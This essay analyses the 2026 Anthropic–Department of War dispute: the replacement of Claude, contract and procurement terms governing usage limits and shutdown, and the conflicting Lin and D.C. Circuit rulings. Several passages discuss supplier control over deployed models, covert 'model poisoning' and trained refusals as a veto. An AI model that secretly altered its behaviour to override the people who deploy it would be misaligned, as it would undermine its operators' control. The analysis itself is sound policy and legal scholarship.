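Claude Gov had no expiring licence, and the department could take as long as it wanted to replace the model. On a Friday, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran that weekend and continued to use it afterwards, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

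Officials had expected replacing Anthropic to be difficult. In February, one conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products in use against Iran.

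Staff had to get security approval for a replacement and detach Claude from each piece of software that used it. Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She also worried that users, who had learned Claude's usual mistakes, might keep checking for those while the new model made different ones.

The department's memo of 5 March set a 180-day deadline, which ran out on 1 September. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors the same date, but TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described it as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. Either the department had extended its deadline by then or it was counting from a later day. On 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude, and Michael expected to finish removing it by the end of the month.

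By early October the Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude, but accounts differ on how smoothly the change went. According to Stan, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on television on 11 October that the change had no operational impact. That is hard to reconcile with the warnings from Stanley and Kahn, or with Michael's earlier statement that integrating a new model took a lot of work. Sankar may have been thinking mainly of Maven, which had switched months before the rest. His company also sells the ability to switch models, so he had a commercial reason to make the change sound easy. Michael was also positive, saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he called the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake.

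A smooth change over seven months is little evidence of how a sudden one would go. If Claude had run on a 72-hour licence and Anthropic had stopped renewing it on 27 February, the model would have shut down by 2 March, in the first days of the war. By Stanley's estimate, the department could not have begun moving to another model until at least six weeks later.

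## Contract terms that permit or forbid a halt

Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov, so it had to rely on contracts to keep the military from using the model in forbidden ways. A supplier that hosts its own model can stop the service, but may have promised to keep it running. Each company's rights depend on a few contract terms and on US procurement law, which strongly favours the government.

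### What each term does in a dispute

A usage limit is a customer's promise not to do certain things with a model. If an agency promises not to track Americans in bulk and does it anyway, the model runs the forbidden search like any other. The developer has a claim for breach of contract, which it can pursue once it finds out.

That claim is mainly for money. Suppliers take contract disputes with the US government to the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals, which can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to keep its promise. Under copyright law, a company that uses software beyond its licence may face an injunction, but Congress has limited the remedy against the government to compensation. The compensation could also be small. If the agency ran the forbidden searches on a service it had already paid for, the developer might struggle to show that it had lost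 anything.

An audit right lets the developer inspect records of how the customer uses the model, or obliges the customer to report on it. Without such evidence, a usage limit is hard to enforce. In federal contracting, however, the government usually audits the supplier. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

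A suspension term lets the supplier pause the service during a dispute. It can stop a forbidden use within minutes, but only if the supplier runs the model. Microsoft used such a power against the Israeli defence ministry in 2025. It would have had less freedom to do this with many US agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for much of the US government, has for years required suppliers who believe an agency has broken their terms to file a claim and keep the service running while the claim is pending.

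Termination for breach ends the contract, often after written notice and time for the customer to fix the breach. If the customer holds the model's weights, the developer can demand that the customer delete them, but the model keeps running until someone does.

A developer can refuse to renew only when the contract expires. That may be later than the initial end date, because many federal contracts give the agency options to extend on the original terms without asking the supplier again. If the licence for a delivered model has no end date, the customer can also keep using the model after the contract ends.

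Transition duties keep a service going after a contract ends. One standard federal clause lets an agency require the contractor to help hand the work to a successor for up to 90 days. Such duties protect troops from suddenly losing a tool, but they also prolong any forbidden use unless the contract excludes that use from the transition.

### The integrator in the middle

Anthropic's usage policy reached the military partly through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy, and Emil Michael's March memo mentions Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A developer in this position has a contract with the integrator, which has a separate contract with the department. If the integrator does not copy the usage limits into the second contract, the department has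 not promised to respect them.

Even if the integrator copied them, a subcontractor usually cannot bring a contract claim against the government. It has to persuade the prime contractor, here the integrator, to bring one on its behalf. The integrator may be reluctant to accuse its biggest customer of misconduct for the sake of a supplier it could replace. The developer could sue the integrator instead, but it would have to prove that the integrator broke its own promise, and it might lose its route into the military market.

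The government can act against the developer much more easily. The court found that after President Trump's order of 27 February, internal State Department messages included instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). A prime contractor given such an instruction has to comply or risk its own contract.

Integrators do not want to be held responsible for the developer's model either. In comments on a proposed GSA rule, Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does once deployed (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An integrator that takes this view is unlikely to volunteer to take responsibility for the military's behaviour.

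### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum for the department (Department of War, 2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Lawyers writing on LexBlog noted that the department had not yet published that language.

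Under an any-lawful-use clause, the developer can object to a use only by arguing that it is illegal, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Illegality is much harder to show than a policy violation, particularly if the facts and the government's legal opinion are both classified. Government lawyers also decide first, since the agency can act on their advice while the developer waits for a court to rule.

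A clause that allows all lawful uses leaves the military a good deal of freedom. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. She thinks any standard that allows all lawful uses invites grave abuses. The department can reply that companies' own rules would be awkward to follow. If Maven has models from four companies with four different policies, staff would have to check which model would answer before asking a question.

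Two other orders in the memorandum affect a supplier's bargaining power, in opposite directions. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which makes the department more dependent on suppliers' continued cooperation. He also ordered modular systems whose parts a third party could replace without the prime contractor's help, and a supplier would gain less by threatening to withdraw if its model were easier to replace.

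### What the suppliers agreed to

In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for its work with the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department asked Anthropic to drop those two limits as well, and the company refused.

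Google accepted looser terms in April. Its agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, it says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of the US population or autonomous weapons, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The Decoder cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who says this phrasing has no legal weight because it discourages such uses without making them a breach. Federal procurement rules support his reading, since they define "shall" as an order and "should" as an expected course of action that officials may depart from if it doesn't suit the circumstances. The Decoder also cites Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who says "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

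The same agreement denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Because this clause covers only lawful decisions, Google can still object to an illegal operation, but the clause gives it no power to stop one. The clause also doesn't cancel any rights Google may have elsewhere in the contract, for instance if the government fails to pay. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That commitment matters more in daily use than the veto clause, because a safety filter can block an answer before anyone has to argue about the contract. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage".

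By 1 May the department had announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Warren wrote on 6 July, two days before Hegseth's deadline, that Congress had still not seen the texts. Congress knew only that the agreements allowed "lawful operational use".

| Supplier | What the military may do | Stated limits | What the supplier may control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Most national security work | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Nothing technical; a claim for breach |
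| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, mostly tied to existing law and policy | Its own safeguards; it says it could terminate for breach |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" happen without human oversight | No veto over lawful decisions; it changes safety settings on request |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | Unpublished | Unpublished |
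| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

In the clause OpenAI published, the department promises not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is narrower than OpenAI's announcement that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

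That promise applies only where a rule requires human control. Suppose the department builds a drone that sends pictures to OpenAI's model and attacks whatever the model picks out. If department policy requires an operator to approve each target, skipping the operator breaks both the policy and the contract. But if senior officials have approved the drone to attack without an operator, no rule requires human control, so the promise does not apply. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows such approvals, and its general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not the same as human control.

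OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, so the department arguably has to keep testing to the 2023 standard after it revises the directive. The sentence about human control has no date, so a court could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force when somebody uses the model, unless an unpublished part of the contract settles the matter.

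So the clause does not clearly forbid any autonomous weapon that existing law and policy allow, but it does turn the department's own policy into a promise to an outside company. An official who could quietly waive an internal rule might hesitate if doing so would also breach a contract.

The surveillance terms go further. The department accepted, in language that OpenAI published on 2 March, that the limit covers deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially bought data, which it might otherwise consider lawful. Because the terms use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they leave out Americans whose data analysts pick up while looking for someone else. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the additions.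 An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflected all three of the company's red lines.

### The contracts The Intercept obtained

The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 heavily redacted pages. They cover the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments to them.

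All four companies agreed to brief the department on the risks of upcoming models and to comment on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. These terms give the companies an advisory role at most.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The hidden text could cover audit rights, a procedure for suspected misuse, or only the government's oversight of OpenAI. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

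Another amendment describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". If that wording had become binding, every refusal the company trained into the model might have counted as a failure to deliver what it had promised. OpenAI says it rejected the language. Biddle reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. In the amendment of 27 February, the text under the same heading is redacted, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the earlier wording.

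### What procurement law adds

The government can end most of its contracts without alleging that the supplier did anything wrong, a right called termination for convenience that suppliers do not have. The government then pays for work already done and the reasonable costs of closing down, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make. Courts consider this right so basic that they have read it into contracts that left it out.

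An agency can also issue a stop-work order, typically for up to 90 days, while it decides what to do. The order stops the contractor's work, such as updates and engineering support, but does not affect a model already installed on the agency's computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic such orders in March 2026.

A supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working, because the standard disputes clause obliges it to "proceed diligently" with the contract until the dispute is resolved. The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, may take 60 days or more to decide a large claim, and an appeal can take years. The ordinary version of the clause applies this duty to disputes that another term of the contract can resolve. For weapons and other work essential to national defence, the department can use a stricter version that also covers claims that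 the government has broken the contract.

A contractor may have the right to stop performing if the government commits a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. Stopping is risky, because if a judge later finds the breach less serious, the contractor is in default and may have to pay the government's extra cost of buying the service elsewhere.

These rules do not automatically apply to the prototype agreements. An announcement reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts, describes OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of agreement that Congress created to attract companies put off by ordinary procurement. Most standard clauses apply only if the parties write them in. OpenAI says it could terminate "as with any contract" if the government violated the terms. That claim would be doubtful under an ordinary federal contract,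 but the parties to an other transaction agreement could have agreed to such a right. The relevant text is not public.

The announcement also shows that the government committed only $1,999,998 of the $200 million ceiling at the start, or about 1%. A department unhappy with its supplier could stop adding money.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress renews for limited periods, can override a supplier's wish to leave. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use the act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

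It is doubtful whether the act reaches that far. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that a limit on military operations is not a term of sale in the usual sense, and that it was asking for the model Anthropic already supplied. An order to retrain the model to refuse less would have been harder to defend, since it would have required the company to make something new. No court settled the question, because Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead.

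### New rules proposed in 2026

GSA proposed its own contract clause for AI in March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to include the clause in every GSA contract for AI. The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial licence or terms of service, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *AI for Government* (2026). A usage policy attached to such a contract could therefore have lost its force wherever it conflicted with the clause.

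After protests from industry, GSA published a narrower version in June, mainly about protecting government data in language models. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the smaller licence this version grants the government, but Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. The clause was still a proposal in late August.

The any-lawful-use clause had removed a supplier's right to object, and President Trump went further for national security systems by seeking to remove its ability to halt them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that also called for a new version of Directive 3000.09, told agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially. Agencies may do this through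 contract clauses "or other means".

Its scope depends on the words at the end of the list, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If they apply to the whole list, a supplier may keep a means of stopping its model as long as the government has agreed to it. If they apply only to modifications, agencies have to remove every supplier's off switch, including those of companies they trust. OpenAI's arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the stricter reading, because the company runs the model's safeguards at its own discretion and a classifier that blocks answers prevents use. Under the looser reading, the department may have given the required approval when it signed the contract.

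The order also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including contracts on which they are subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may apply it that way, but a usage limit that exists only in a contract doesn't give anyone the capability to disable a system.

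Congress could settle some of these questions by law. In April, Axios described Congress's efforts on military AI as stalled, but a Senate panel later approved rules on human supervision. If those rules became law, OpenAI's clause would forbid more than it does now, because the law would require human control in more cases.

### A forbidden use discovered on a Monday

Suppose a developer licenses a model to an integrator, which runs it on a closed network for an agency of the Department of War. The developer's policy forbids bulk tracking of Americans, and that limit is in both the developer's contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the agency. The developer may end the licence if a breach continues for ten days after written notice. One of the developer's engineers has a security clearance and works at a military headquarters. On Monday morning, she sees staff using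 the model to sort the location records of two million Americans.

A contractor's employee who suspects a violation of law can't email her manager about it, because what she saw is probably classified. She can tell colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, including the company's cleared lawyers. She can also report the suspected violation to the department's inspector general, and federal law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for doing so. She may not shut the model down herself, even if she has an administrator's password. Using it for that purpose would exceed what the agency has authorised, and she could be prosecuted for a computer crime.

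On Tuesday the lawyers send the integrator a written notice demanding an end to the tracking and asking it to preserve the logs. The ten days end on Friday of the following week. The developer can also take its objection directly to the contracting officer, who is free to ignore it.

On Wednesday, the integrator passes on the agency's reply that government lawyers consider the tracking legal because the agency bought the data on the open market. The developer's complaint still stands, since the usage limit forbids bulk tracking whether or not it is legal. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the same reply might have resolved the complaint.

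During the dispute, the developer can turn down new work it has not promised, such as tuning the model to handle location records better. It can also withhold its next model if no contract obliges it to deliver one. It probably has to keep fixing faults in the current model, because it agreed to do that and the dispute does not suspend the duty.

On Friday the developer asks the integrator to bring a claim against the government on its behalf. The developer may also repeat in public that its policy forbids mass surveillance, as long as it reveals nothing classified or confidential. By then the agency has had the whole week to sort the records. Even if the licence ends a week later, somebody at the agency or the integrator will have to switch the model off.

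The developer's position changes with the contract and with where the model runs:

| If instead | What the developer may do that week |
|---|---|
| It hosts the model, and the contract allows immediate suspension for this breach | Suspend the agency's account on Monday |
| It hosts the model, and the contract requires it to keep performing during disputes | Object and file a claim; cutting the service off risks a default |
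| The contract allows any lawful use | Ask for the legal basis, and claim a breach only if it can argue that the tracking is illegal |
| The government has placed a valid order under the Defense Production Act | Keep supplying the model while it challenges the order in court |

The agency can act against the developer without proving a breach. On Tuesday afternoon it could have the integrator stop all the developer's work under the contract. The engineer would have to leave the headquarters, but the model would keep sorting the records.

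## The court fight over whether Anthropic sought a veto

Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over whether the company could prohibit any lawful uses of Claude, not over a particular forbidden use. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic said it wanted to keep two limits in a contract. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the government's response.

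### The talks and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Until then the restrictions had caused no trouble, and the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her ruling of 27 August 2026, mostly from undisputed facts.

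Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and that he was not "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, an objection that a more reliable model would not remove.

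The argument was already becoming public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.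 He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud and also supplies the department, to choose between Anthropic and the department.

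### Michael's memorandum

The department wrote down its reasons only after it had announced the decision. Michael dated his four-page memorandum Monday 2 March, one business day after the two posts. He argued that by insisting on limits stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. In his account, the risk grew in four steps:

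1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department beyond what the law requires.
2. It demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. It used the talks for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed.

Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines.

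The second and fourth steps refer to particular events, which Michael described only later, in declarations to the California court. The "approval role" came from a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to one of the department's software suppliers. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the legality of the use, its morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not claim that Anthropic had done anything to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

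Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, one from 2010 (section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code) and one from 2018 (section 4713 of title 41). The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's answer

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress lets only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under the 2018 law. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about working with it, and it estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When it sued, Anthropic had not yet seen all of the government's reasons. Its brief to the D.C. Circuit lists a determination dated 3 March that the company did not receive until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

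Anthropic answered the charge that it might disable Claude by explaining that it could not access or switch off Claude Gov after delivery. The government soon retreated from the charge. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk of model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They were now concerned about "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train a future model to follow its own moral and policy judgments.

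Poisoning is harder to disprove than remote access, because the department's tests might miss it. But any AI company could poison a model, so the department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its two usage limits. The telephone claim rests on Michael's description of a meeting, which he gave in a declaration more than three months later. Even by his account, Anthropic was offering to make exceptions to its limits.

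### A usage limit, a telephone call and a trained refusal

Hegseth and Michael used the word "veto" for arrangements that would give Anthropic quite different amounts of control.

Under a fixed usage limit, Anthropic refuses two categories of use in advance, and no operation has to wait for its answer. Formally, this gives Anthropic veto-level control over those categories. But the department can still proceed on a network that Anthropic can't reach, so during an operation the limit works much like advice.

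The telephone call would be prior approval, the strongest level of control. If a base were attacked at three in the morning and the operators couldn't keep up, the commander might want Claude to choose and attack targets by itself. The contract forbids this unless Anthropic agrees, so if nobody answers the telephone, the use stays forbidden. If somebody does answer, a company employee has to rule on a live battle while knowing little about it. Michael had good reason to object to this arrangement, since no commander could plan around it. But it would apply only to uses that the contract otherwise banned completely, so it would give the commander one more option than the fixed limit does. Claude would work the same way whether or not anyone called.

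A trained refusal takes effect immediately, without anyone at Anthropic knowing. It is a veto that the company exercises months in advance over every request the model classifies as forbidden. An all-lawful-uses clause would not by itself remove trained refusals, because changing a contract does not change a model's weights.

| | Level of control | If Anthropic does not respond | Can it stop a task on a closed military network? |
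|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed usage limit | Veto over two categories on paper, close to advisory in practice | The use stays forbidden | No |
| Telephone approval, as Michael described it | Prior approval of each exception | The exception stays forbidden | No, unless the department chooses to comply |
| Trained refusal | Veto, set during training | The model refuses anyway | Yes, if the model recognises the request |

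Michael's memorandum cited the usage limit and the alleged approval role as evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto, although neither could stop Claude from running. The appeals court in Washington later gave more weight to trained refusals.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin first blocked the government's measures on 26 March, while the case continued. Her order left the department free to stop using Claude and change suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

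Lin began her analysis of the designation with the 2010 law, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier to guard against an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, secretly build harmful functions into it or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause. If it did, she reasoned, the secretary could exclude any company he found arrogant or difficult, and the law would no longer limit him. The department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

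Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the department's regulations require. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Much of the evidence came from the government. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael treated its dealings with the press as part of the risk in his memorandum. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

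The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that it had acted only when Anthropic refused the contract clause. This was a serious argument, since the timing was as consistent with a response to the refusal as with a response to the speech. Lin answered that the usage limits had been in place for two years without complaint. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model, whatever rights the contract gave the department. If that was the real concern, signing the clause would not have removed it.

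Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military. Afterwards, the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had begun to use, according to news reports. I find this less telling than Lin did, because a government can need a supplier it distrusts, and that need makes the distrust more worrying. Michael's email is harder to explain, because he was hoping to sign a contract with Anthropic two days after he called it an unacceptable threat to national security.

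She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond. If the department had shown Anthropic its reasons first, the company could have quickly corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models.

The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. When she asked at a hearing whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

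Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. His argument is strong against requiring approval by telephone and against refusals that testing missed. It is weaker against a contractual limit, which leaves commanders unsure what they are allowed to do with Claude but does not make the model less likely to work.

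### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the 19 May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June, and that Anthropic filed a second petition to cover the new decision.

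On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They applied the 2018 law, which is broader than the 2010 one. It covers the risk that "any person" may, among other things, sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

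The majority found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed such a risk, and gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks.
- These restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- The department and Anthropic had recently disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

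Defense News quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This differs from the danger Michael emphasised in March because nobody at Anthropic would have to act during the operation. It is also more realistic, since a model's trained refusals still work on a closed network.

However, the evidence that this danger was serious looks thin. The only refusals Lin described were by the commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic helped fix them. A model that refuses one request is still running and will normally answer the next. The overseas dispute appears to be the incident that Lin called a single remark followed by no action. A contract disagreement cannot make an installed model stop working, but it could matter later if a company trains its next model to refuse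 a use it considers forbidden.

The majority's first reason would apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse some tasks, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic differed from them because it would not sign the clause. A supplier that promises to support all lawful uses gives the department some reason to expect it to fix an unwanted refusal.

Both of Anthropic's constitutional claims failed. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice of the exclusion and a fair opportunity to contest it.

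Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she read the 2018 law narrowly, as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She found that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "otherwise manipulate". If "manipulate" has its broadest sense, everyone who designs software manipulates how it operates, so nearly every supplier would pose a supply chain risk. If the phrase takes its meaning from the earlier words "sabotage" and "maliciously", it covers only hostile interference. The majority's side can point out that Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, but that change widens who can pose a risk without settling what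 they have to do. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
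| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do open contract terms and built-in limits count? | No, the law concerns covert sabotage | Yes, if they leave the department unsure that the model will perform |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, the reason was a refused contract term |
| Due process | Violated, because notice came too late | Satisfied by prompt notice and a later chance to respond |
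| Result | The measures are unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, and the 2018 law bars every court except the D.C. Circuit from reviewing an exclusion made under it. Lin therefore could not cancel the second designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Trump's order or the first designation.

Because the two laws are worded differently, a company can be a supply chain risk under one and not the other. The department needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems, including products that other contractors build for it. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the same division in April, after the courts' first orders.

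The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging what the same officials did to Anthropic in the same week. Part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott of Anthropic's private business, which look much more like punishment than one department's decision about what to buy. But she also found that the designation itself was retaliation, and the Washington majority rejected that explanation for the matching designation it reviewed.

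On due process, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the government should have given Hesai a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when national security urgently requires immediate action. Lin found no such urgency in Anthropic's case, noting that the department itself decides when to deploy any new Claude model.

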